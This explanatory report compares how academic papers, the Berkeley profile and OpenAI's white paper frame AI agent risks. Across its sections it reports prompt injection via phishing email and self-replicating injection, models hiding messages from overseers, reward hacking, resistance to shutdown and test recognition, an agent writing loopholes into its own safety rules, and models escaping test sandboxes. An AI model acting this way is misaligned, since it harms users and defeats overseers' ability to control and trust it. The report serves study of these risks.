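# How academic, developer and government frameworks describe the risks of AI agents

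## What AI agents are, and how their risk frameworks can be compared

An AI agent (or agentic AI system) is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, university researchers, AI companies and governments have published risk frameworks that set out what can go wrong with agents and who should prevent it. These authors define agents differently and write for different readers, so comparing their frameworks requires common terms and a fixed set of questions.

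### From chatbot to agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares how a chatbot and an agent would handle the request "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight". The chatbot replies with a recipe and leaves the shopping to the user. The agent works out which ingredients are needed, finds sellers, places the orders and has everything delivered with a printed recipe.

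The agent can do this because it has parts that a plain chatbot lacks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as a model with instructions and a memory, which a chatbot may also have, plus planning, tools and protocols. Planning turns the request into a series of steps. Tools let the model act on other systems, in this case a web browser, a shop's ordering page and a payment service. Protocols are standard ways of communicating with tools and other agents. Memory matters more than in a chat because the agent has to carry facts from one step to the next, such as that the first shop has run out of cocoa.

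Permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools. An agent that can only read a shop's prices can do little damage, while one that holds the user's payment card can do a good deal. IMDA separates this range of permitted actions from autonomy, which is the agent's freedom to decide when and how to act. Two cake agents with the same card can differ widely in autonomy. One might ask the user to confirm every step, while the other makes its planned purchases and a person checks the record afterwards, if at all.

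These additions change how harm comes about. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of agents on the market, point out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. For example, a chatbot's bad recipe does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent can spend a user's money on a bad purchase itself. The boundary is blurry, since many chatbots now search the web and some run code. The catalogue leaves out any system without a meaningfully higher degree of agency than the ChatGPT of 2024, which could already search the web.

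By the second half of 2026 agents were in wide but uneven use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Use by individuals has grown faster. OpenAI's agent Codex began as a tool for programmers, and *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers from outside software development. In August the head of Codex announced 20 million, according to the Chinese news article *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (字母榜, 2026). The two figures may not be directly comparable, because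 internal data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC gave a similar total for all of OpenAI's coding and work agents together.

How people use agents probably matters more for risk than how many people use them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed Codex usage data and found that more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June. People who delegate work on that scale are unlikely to watch each step.

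### The people around an agent

Shavit and colleagues also imagine a user who does not live in Japan and asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this.

The developer is the organisation that trains the model the agent runs on, and it could have made the model more reliable. The deployer builds the model into a working agent, or uses an agent in its business, and it could have blocked any purchase that the user had not expressly approved. The user gives the agent its task, and could have declined to let a system with a known record of mistakes make purchases. The airline is a third party, which means anyone affected by an agent who did not build, deploy or instruct it. It could have demanded proof that a person wanted the ticket, but most third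 parties have no similar way to protect themselves. For example, a traveller who finds the last seat gone cannot tell that an agent took it.

Shavit and colleagues observe that with so many parties involved, each can blame the others, and someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm may be blamed for it. The roles also overlap. In their example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the developer, but it shares the role of deployer with the firm that wrote the app, because OpenAI runs the infrastructure that connects the model to its tools. The term "deployer" is also broad enough to cover both the software firm that builds a customer service agent and the bank that buys it, although the two know very different things about what the agent might do.

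### Five questions for every framework

A framework, in the sense used throughout, is a published document about what risks agents pose and what someone should do about them, whether or not it has legal force. It defines its object, names harms and assigns duties, and it carries some degree of force, which may be very slight. Five questions follow from this, because harm needs two of them:

1. What counts as an agent?
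2. Whose harm counts?
3. Where does harm come from?
4. Who must act?
5. What force does the document have?

A framework's definition of an agent determines which systems the rest of the framework covers. IMDA acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent", and Casper and colleagues decline to propose a definition. Shavit and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which suits research but is awkward for a rule that must either apply or not. Small differences in wording can change whether a system is covered. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), uses a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which agentic systems generally consist of several co-ordinated agents. A single cake-shopping agent might fall outside this definition. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful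 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, clearly includes that agent because its definition covers systems of "one or more agents".

The second question is who is harmed. Frameworks written for companies tend to list losses to companies, such as leaked trade secrets or a deleted codebase, although IMDA's list also includes unfair decisions about grants and hiring, which harm the applicants. Direct harm is damage traceable to particular actions of a particular agent, such as the plane ticket. Systemic harm builds up across many actions, agents or years, and no single action or agent is responsible for it. If millions of shopping agents all came to favour the same few large sellers, small shops might close, and nobody could trace the closures to a particular purchase. A framework that covers only direct harm would leave out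 these closures, even if it covered cases like the plane ticket thoroughly.

Harms from AI agents have different causes, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures (the agent does its job badly), vulnerabilities (an attacker can turn the agent against its user) and abuse (somebody uses the agent for harmful ends). The best-known vulnerability is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware because it follows instructions in a phishing email, a problem that better reasoning about the user's task would not solve.

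Multi-agent risk arises from interactions between agents rather than from any one agent, so testing each agent alone would miss it. In IMDA's example from supply chain management, one agent makes up an inventory figure, and the agents downstream order far too much stock or too little. The downstream agents may each have worked as intended, given the figure they received.

The frameworks share a set of safeguards but often disagree about who should apply them. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and tools that its current task needs, so the cake agent gets a grocery budget and no access to airlines. The deployer can usually set that limit, but a user may not know that the setting exists, and a developer may never learn what the agent is for. Human approval requires an agent to stop and get a person's consent before certain actions, such as payments. This puts part of the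 burden back on the person who approves. A known weakness is approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many requests to accept them without checking. IMDA asks for humans to remain accountable, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

The documents range from laws backed by fines to research papers that bind nobody. Most lie in between, and even a voluntary document can gain force indirectly. Shavit and colleagues write of "baseline best practices" and avoid the legal term "standard of care", which means the conduct a court expects of a prudent party. But they hope these practices will inform contracts, insurance, regulation and the thinking of courts, in which case a deployer who ignored a white paper might have to justify that decision in court.

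### The frameworks, and why these

The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- June 2023: Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe properties that make a system more agentic and the harms to expect from them.
- 2023: OpenAI publishes its white paper on governing agents.
- 2024: Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a long report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants.
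- 2025: Google explains its approach to agent security, and academic researchers turn to multi-agent risk.
- 22 January 2026: Singapore launches its framework for organisations that deploy agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, presents as the first of its kind. IMDA revised it on 20 May after feedback from industry, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records.
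- 1 May 2026: the six cyber security agencies release their joint guidance, a date that comes from a notice by one of the two US agencies in the group, CISA (2026).
- 2026: developers answer a US government request for comment on agent security.

The remaining governments are China and the European Union. Unlike the other cases, the EU's AI Act regulates AI in general and was not written for agents. This report includes it because a comparison of the frameworks' legal force would be lopsided without binding law.

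Otherwise, the selection favours documents specifically about agents. General AI frameworks are far more numerous, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps many of them against one another, shows strong coverage of agent risks only in those written to address them. The selected documents also come from different stages of deployment. Chan and colleagues wrote before agents were widely available to the public and had to anticipate harms, whereas the cyber agencies wrote for organisations that already used agents. The authors have different roles too, as some study agents, some sell them, and some are responsible for the safety of a country's networks. This variety makes it possible to ask whether an author's position shapes the choice of harms.

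A stricter definition of "framework" would make the list much shorter. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, identifies Singapore's as apparently the only formal framework devoted to agents. That finding is out of date now that the cyber agencies have published their guidance. The stricter definition would also exclude OpenAI's white paper and all the academic work, where many of the ideas first appeared.

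Catalogues of agents are not among the cases, because they record what companies disclose and assign no duties, but they are a useful check on the frameworks. Of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2024, only 13 had a published safety policy, and 6 had published results of outside safety testing. A successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents in more depth. What product teams do can also differ greatly from what frameworks recommend. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agents for a living, notes that existing accounts of agent risk mostly take a top-down view, from governance documents and expert analysis.

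The labels "academic", "developer" and "government" are rough because they identify who published a document, which is not always who shaped it. IMDA gathered its best practices with the help of leading companies, and its diagram of an agent draws in part on a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Some documents fit none of the labels. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out ten principles for managing agents in a companion report, and their more than 100 contributors come from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. One member of the steering committee, Tegan Maharaj, also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and another works for IMDA.

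## Academic frameworks: from properties of agency to risks between agents

Chan and colleagues wrote the earliest of the main documents, in which they reasoned from what makes a system agentic to the harms it might cause. They wrote for researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability, who had mostly studied automated decisions in areas such as health care, finance and policing. A 2025 report widens the subject to interactions between agents, and a 2026 profile from the University of California, Berkeley turns academic ideas about agent risk into guidance for companies.

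### Four properties of agency

Chan and colleagues do not draw a line between agents and other software. They name four properties, and the more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agentic it is:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal that people give it without instructions on how to get there.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
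- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, looks through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. WebGPT, an experimental model that could browse the web, already did this to some extent.

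The automatic reviewer has more of all four properties than a search engine, though Chan and colleagues do not go through them one at a time. The user names a topic but leaves open which papers are relevant, which is underspecification. The reviewer is more goal-directed because it acts as if it were trying to produce a complete review, while a search engine only answers a query. It also shows more long-term planning, since what it finds in one paper determines where it looks next. Its impact is more direct because nobody checks the result of one search before the next begins. Directness probably rises least of the four, because the product is a document and a person still decides what to do with it. A reviewer that also submitted grant applications would be much more agentic. Not having to say which papers matter is convenient, but Chan and colleagues add that the user is also no longer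 able to say, and so loses control.

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. A factory robot may work for long periods without an operator, but its actions affect only the product it is making, so the authors call it autonomous but not agentic. IMDA's "autonomy", the freedom to decide when and how to act, is closer to what the authors call underspecification.

The vocabulary spread quickly. OpenAI borrowed the term "agentic AI systems" for its white paper the same year, and Casper and colleagues used the four properties to decide which systems belonged in their catalogue. Many customer service products marketed as agentic did not qualify. The properties have no scale, so another team could have drawn the line elsewhere. The lack of a scale also affects one of Chan and colleagues' proposals, to forbid systems above some threshold of agency in sectors such as energy, finance and criminal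 justice. Such a rule would need a measure of agency, and they list developing one as future work.

### From the properties to the harms

They list systemic harm first, together with delayed harm. Even a system that makes only low-stakes decisions can cause systemic harm. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

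The link to agency is clearest in their discussion of social media. Some platforms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to choose what to show people. If the reward is a user's engagement over months, the system has an incentive to change what the user likes or believes, since some users are easier to keep engaged than others. That incentive depends on goal-directedness and long-term planning. A recommender trained only to maximize the next click would have much less incentive to change users' tastes.

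The rent example fits less well, because Chan and colleagues do not say how the algorithm rates on their four properties. A simple formula might also have had the same effect if enough landlords had used it. Systemic harm may therefore depend as much on how widely people use a system as on how agentic it is.

Collective disempowerment is the loss of a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself. A government might hand taxation policy to a system in one step, or separate groups might each delegate a little more without any of them taking a worrying risk. Underspecification makes delegation tempting, because a system that needs few instructions can take over a whole function. It also makes delegation dangerous, because people find it hard to specify a goal correctly, and a system may behave quite differently in surroundings it was not trained for. Long-term planning makes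 a system harder to understand, because an explanation of one decision does not explain the plan behind a series of them. The paper follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in arguing that political authority loses its legitimacy when people cannot know the reasons for its decisions.

Agents might also concentrate power in what Chan and colleagues, borrowing a term from Burrell and Fourcade, call the "coding elite", the software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control widely used algorithms. This harm follows from the economics of agents more than from any one property. Adding computing power and data is a reliable way to make systems more agentic, and large companies have the most of both. More agentic systems could also do work that earlier algorithms could not, such as running a business, which would extend their owners' influence. *Agentic Inequality*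 (2025) develops this concern by distinguishing between differences in the availability, quality and number of people's agents. Because agents can compete directly with one another, a person with better or more agents may gain at everyone else's expense.

The last category, harms yet to be identified, includes two specific mechanisms. The first is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unforeseen way to score well. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the course and drove in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. The second is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as acquiring money, which are useful for almost any purpose. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth and to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off, but they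 warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Goal-directedness drives both mechanisms, and planning makes the second more likely because a system that looks ahead has more use for resources.

### Why people would build agents anyway

Chan and colleagues give five reasons why companies would not hold back from building agents despite these dangers. More agentic systems need less human labour, and they can find solutions that nobody would have thought to specify. The paper's example is the move that confused onlookers when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Armed forces may fear that rivals will act faster than human commanders can. Scientists want the discovery and the status, and the paper quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Regulation in 2023 did little to prevent this, because the plans of the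 EU and the UK covered particular uses of AI, not the development of agents.

The remaining, technical reason is that agency may emerge from general improvements without anyone designing it in. For example, researchers found that language models are much better at multi-step reasoning when the prompt includes "let's think step by step", and this ability is useful for carrying out long tasks.

Chan and colleagues predicted that more computing power and data would make systems appreciably more agentic even without a technical breakthrough, though they did not claim that systems of much greater agency were coming soon. They also expected companies to deploy agents despite the agents' failures, because hype and investment would outweigh caution. Millions of people now use agents, which bears out the first prediction, and the thin safety documentation that Casper and colleagues found is at least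 consistent with the second. The point about regulation is the most out of date, since the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

### Does talk of agency excuse people?

One objection is that calling software an agent distracts from the people responsible for it. Saying that "the agent" bought a plane ticket, for example, may leave out the company that sold the agent. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate, since the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee, who is plainly also an agent, causes harm. They chose the word partly to counter the view that designers fully control what they build. They also argue that people who think AI agency is impossible will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

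This reply shows that the two ideas are compatible, but the objection is about how people will talk and assign blame. The paper offers little evidence on that. It cites a survey about fictional robots, in which respondents tended to hold developers, not the machines, morally responsible. Unlike those respondents, a company facing a claim for damages has a motive to blame the machine. The comparison with employers is also limited. Negligent hiring requires carelessness, so it doesn't cover cases where everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did harm.

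The other objection is that the argument is techno-deterministic, meaning it treats AI development as inevitable and society as merely adapting to it. If agents will be built whatever anyone does, nobody is accountable for building them and there is little point in regulating them. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign for a ban and also study how to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. They accept that such study might add to the sense of inevitability, and suggest that researchers take care over how they frame their work.

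That is a rather weak defence, and there is a better one in their own list of reasons. Profit, military rivalry, prestige and the absence of rules result from human decisions, and other decisions could change them. The paper proposes some, including limits on computing power and a regulator that would approve algorithms before release, as the United States does with drugs. Emergent agency is harder to deal with in this way. If it appears as a by-product of better general-purpose models, a ban on building agents would not cover it, and regulators would have to control the models or what people do with them.

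### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Chan and colleagues mostly consider a single system and the people around it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only risks that could not arise in essentially the same way with one system. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report. Most of the report's 44 authors work at universities and research institutes, but some are at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so "academic" is again only a rough label.

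Their restriction excludes the problem of alignment, which is how to make an agent pursue the goals its makers or users intend. They argue that solving this problem would not be enough, because two agents that do what their owners intend can still conflict if the owners' interests differ. They sort the failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate, which gives three failure modes that Singapore's framework later took up.

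**Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. The paper reports a driving experiment in which one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described pictures of road scenes, and the two copies chose what to do. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5 percent), while copies with it failed in 31 of 40 (77.5 percent).

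Testing either copy alone against the rules it had learned would presumably have found nothing wrong. The experiment is therefore a good demonstration of multi-agent risk, but it does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers deliberately created the clash. Cars that could exchange messages might also agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents communicate better, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources.

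**Conflict** is their term for any failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ. It includes both war and the overfishing of a lake. In a mild example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little, but other diners can't find tables. Piatti and colleagues tested cooperation more systematically by having 15 language models manage a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

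**Collusion** is unwanted cooperation, typically between competitors at the expense of their customers. The main evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. According to research the report cites, adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 percent across non-monopoly markets. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other.

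This case resembles the rent-setting algorithm, but the concern about rents was that many landlords relied on one system, whereas at the petrol stations separate systems adapted to one another. No company needs to intend the result, so competition law written with human conspirators in mind may not apply. Remedies are also difficult to design. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists open problems from earlier work, including how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

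Supervisors who read the messages between agents might not catch collusion either. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could decode it and an equally capable overseer would not notice. Success rose with the power of the model, from zero for the much older GPT-2 to 18 percent for GPT-3.5 and 26 percent for GPT-4. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the results don't show whether models would do so unprompted. Hammond and colleagues argue that conflict and collusion in general could also get worse as agents improve, because these problems stem from the agents' goals.

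### What makes these failures more likely

The report then describes seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not, as the seller of a used car may know its faults. Bargains then break down, or agents deceive each other.
- **Network effects:** small changes in the agents, or in which agents are connected, greatly change the behaviour of the whole group.
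- **Selection pressures:** training, and the choices of the people who buy and deploy agents, favour undesirable traits such as aggression.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make promises that others believe, so everybody misses out on gains from cooperation.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless systems combine into a group with goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
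- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weak points.

The authors say that the list is not exhaustive and that the factors overlap. A conflict might begin with an information asymmetry, escalate through a feedback loop and persist because neither side can make a credible promise.

They also ran an experiment on network effects. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and after each round it tried to answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Some of that decline may reflect omitted details rather than added falsehoods, but an agent that relies on the eighth version is missing facts either way.

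Attackers can also spread errors deliberately. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through self-replicating prompt injection, with each infected agent passing the attack on during ordinary exchanges. Many agents also run on a small number of models and may therefore share the same flaws. Chan and colleagues worried about this concentration as a matter of power, but it is also a technical weakness, since one fault could affect a large share of the world's agents at once.

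The choice of model can also affect how well groups of agents cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a cooperation game over several generations, each of which could inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, while groups running on Google's Gemini often fell below 60 percent. These models are now old, so their ranking probably means little, but the differences between them suggest that a developer's training decisions can influence how groups of agents behave.

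Hammond and colleagues want researchers and developers to test agents together, not only in isolation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) supports this, arguing that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. It is less clear who could run such tests, because a company can test its own agents together, but other people own the agents they will meet in a market or on the road. Who should pay when no single system caused the harm is also unsettled, and the report lists this as a subject for further work.

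Much of the evidence comes from laboratory simulations or from pricing and trading algorithms far simpler than current agents, because groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025. The authors acknowledge that they write mainly from a technical perspective. They give social questions less space and treat inequality between people with better and worse agents only as one of several implications for ethics.

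### The Berkeley profile: academic ideas for practitioners

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. The profile is written for organisations that develop and deploy agents, but it says regulators can also use it to judge whether a company has followed leading practice. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (Coletta, 2026) explains that the profile keeps the structure of a general AI framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so that companies can fit agents into procedures they already know. The NIST framework's four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risks.

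The profile turns the academic idea of degrees of agency into a scale that companies can apply. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from L0, at which a human has direct control, to L5, at which the user only observes. The top two levels require extra safeguards, such as emergency shutdown and comprehensive logs of the agent's actions. The scale seems mainly to measure how much control the user keeps, which corresponds to directness of impact. An agent that makes long, obscure plans but asks for approval at each step might therefore receive a low level, although Chan and colleagues would consider it fairly agentic.

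Its range of harms is the broadest of the three documents. Coletta lists eight categories:

1. discrimination and toxic content
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious use
5. problems in how people interact with agents
6. loss of control
7. socioeconomic and environmental harm
8. failures and limitations of the AI system itself

One of the profile's larger additions is malicious use. Chan and colleagues concentrate on unintended harms, and Hammond and colleagues consider attackers mainly in systems with several agents. The profile also covers a single criminal using a single agent, including the possibility that agents could automate parts of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Another addition is the risk that people will trust a humanlike agent too much, tell it more than they should and find its decisions hard to contest.

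The Berkeley profile gives its most extensive guidance on loss of control, according to PPC Land. This risk includes agents that copy themselves, resist shutdown or hide their intentions to pass a safety test. In one of the profile's scenarios, a company asks an agent to help draft the agent's own safety rules, and it quietly favours wording with loopholes. In 2023 Chan and colleagues had only early signs of such behaviour, which they placed under harms yet to be identified. By 2026 the Berkeley profile could cite evidence that advanced models sometimes resist shutdown and recognise when someone is testing them.

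The profile retains much of the earlier work. It lists collective disempowerment among the socioeconomic harms and collusion among the system failures, and warns that an agent that is safe in isolation may still contribute to harm in a group. Its treatment of the concentration of power has changed more. Chan and colleagues asked who controls the algorithms, whereas the profile, in Coletta's summary, refers to unequal access to agents. Unequal access is a milder concern, and companies that sell agents could address it by selling more of them.

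Coletta's list has no separate entry for miscoordination or for conflict between agents with different owners. The profile advises companies not to reward agents solely for beating other agents, since they may learn to sabotage one another. This advice helps within one company but does little to prevent an arms race or the overuse of a common resource, where each company's agent may be doing just what its owner wants. The profile also has no obvious counterpart to Chan and colleagues' proposal to keep highly agentic systems out of some sectors, which is understandable because it is a manual for organisations that have already decided to use agents.

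The profile is much more specific about who should do what. Developers should build in defences suited to the agent's autonomy, and vendors should disclose risks and assess security. Companies that buy agents should write safeguards into their contracts, and users should give clear objectives and review requests for approval. Many of the controls are familiar, including least privilege and human approval for high-risk actions. To avoid overwhelming people with approval requests, the profile proposes that software monitor routine actions, human reviewers handle anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handle the most critical cases.

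For lower-stakes work, the monitor can itself be an AI system, which the profile calls a guardian agent. Hammond and colleagues warn that using one AI system to oversee another depends on the two not cooperating, and the experiments with hidden messages suggest that an overseer can miss what passes between other agents. The profile recommends limiting what agents can share to prevent covert channels, but it also says that agents' ability to recognise tests makes collusion harder to assess. Complete logs make it possible to trace a harmful action, but they can also amount to continuous surveillance of the people who work with the agent.

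The university research centre behind the profile cannot compel anyone to adopt these measures, although PPC Land writes that the profile "mandates" many of them. The profile can only have influence through buyers' contracts, regulators' expectations and other people's guidance. There are early signs that it is influencing guidance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites the profile in support of assessing how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

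Agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the people behind them overlap. Alan Chan led the 2023 paper and helped organise the 2025 report. Bay Area Science's event notice, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026), lists him and a manager from the Cooperative AI Foundation as panellists at the profile's launch.

The Berkeley profile acknowledges that methods for measuring emergent behaviour, deception and long-term harm remain underdeveloped, so a company that follows the profile may have no good way to tell whether it has reduced the systemic harms on the list. Managing the risks of agents also takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, and the profile predicts that competition and the pursuit of profit will lead some companies to spend too little on it.

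## OpenAI's practices for governing agents

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, was the first major framework from a developer. It was published in December 2023, when models could complete only a limited range of real tasks. There was very little earlier guidance about agents to draw on, whereas the Berkeley profile could draw on several years of it. The paper proposes seven practices for developers, deployers and users, and lists open questions about each. OpenAI published it alongside a programme of grants, worth $10,000 to $100,000 each, for research on the effects of agents and on ways to make them safe.

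### Four components of "agenticness"

For Shavit and colleagues, a system's agenticness depends on how well it can reach difficult goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes, while people supervise it only lightly. They break this down into four components:

- **Goal complexity:** how hard the system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more of this than one that only sorts texts into the two subjects.
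- **Environmental complexity:** how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. An expert at every board game ranks above an expert at chess alone.
- **Adaptability:** how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer service staff do better here than software that follows fixed rules.
- **Independent execution:** how far the system can reliably reach its goals without human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of this than one that needs a driver throughout.

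Chan and colleagues' four properties mostly describe how a system acts, while Shavit and colleagues' components of agenticness also describe how well it performs. Because only reliable performance counts as independent execution, an agent that works unsupervised for hours but does the job badly would score low on that component, yet it may be more dangerous than a competent agent. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance on a given task, but their definitions make the two hard to separate.

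### An accountable party for every direct harm

The paper bases its case for shared responsibility on the plane ticket to Japan, a purchase that the developer, the deployer, the user or the airline could each have prevented. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) added that the developer could have trained the model to ask when it was unsure, and the deployer could have monitored the agent for risky actions. Shavit warned that perhaps nobody in particular would feel responsible, and then nobody would have a reason to fix the problem.

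The paper therefore recommends that at least one person, company or other legal entity, and not just an AI system, be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, because a party that expects to pay for a harm has an incentive to prevent it. Shavit's real example was Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline tried to blame the chatbot but lost the case.

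Shavit and colleagues would find the accountable party by comparing what each party did with an agreed baseline of good practice. If the deployer of the shopping agent had skipped a confirmation step that everyone expects, the deployer would be accountable for the ticket. The method gives no answer when every party has met the baseline and the agent buys the ticket anyway. By the paper's own principle, somebody should still be accountable in that case. Shavit and colleagues make no firm recommendation about who, but they suggest that it depends on context. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using a similar agent at home, where more might fall on the company behind the app.

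### The seven practices

**Evaluating suitability.** The deployer or the user should check that an agent can do the job before relying on it. This is difficult for long tasks because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50) and a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. To complete 95 percent of 50-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of steps right.

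An agent's errors are rarely independent. It may notice a mistake and correct it, or an early misreading may spoil everything that follows, so testing each step alone can make an agent look more or less reliable than it is. One early deployer, which was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Shavit and colleagues note that such tests do not show whether the agent can chain the steps together, and they see few better options than testing the whole task in realistic conditions. How much testing is enough remains an open question.

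**Limiting actions and requiring approval.** Some mistakes are too serious to risk even once, such as a large, irreversible payment. The deployer can require the agent to get approval first or can block the action entirely, and developers and users can add their own limits. The paper leaves open which actions need approval, how to give users enough context to judge them, and how to keep users from approving actions without properly reviewing them. An agent may also find a way around a ban. For example, an agent that cannot buy a ticket but can send email might persuade somebody else to buy one.

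A stronger limit is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the authors warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, recounts how the company's own models later escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards for the tests, compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

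**Setting default behaviour.** Users never state all their preferences, so the developer should train sensible assumptions into the model, for example that people would rather not spend money. The deployer can add others in its instructions to the model. When in doubt, the agent should choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal or ask the user what they want. This might have stopped the agent from buying the ticket to Japan, even without an approval step. But an agent that asks too often is a nuisance and may collect sensitive information. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also does not settle which default should take priority when two conflict, or whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for a missing one.

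**Making activity legible.** The deployer should show users a record of the agent's actions and, where possible, its reasoning, so that they can spot errors. Language models make this fairly easy because they can write out their reasoning before they act. But the written reasoning doesn't always match what determined the answer, and it can be thousands of words long for each action. Shavit and colleagues ask whether deployers should have to disclose this reasoning, and how users could find the few doubtful actions among many sound ones.

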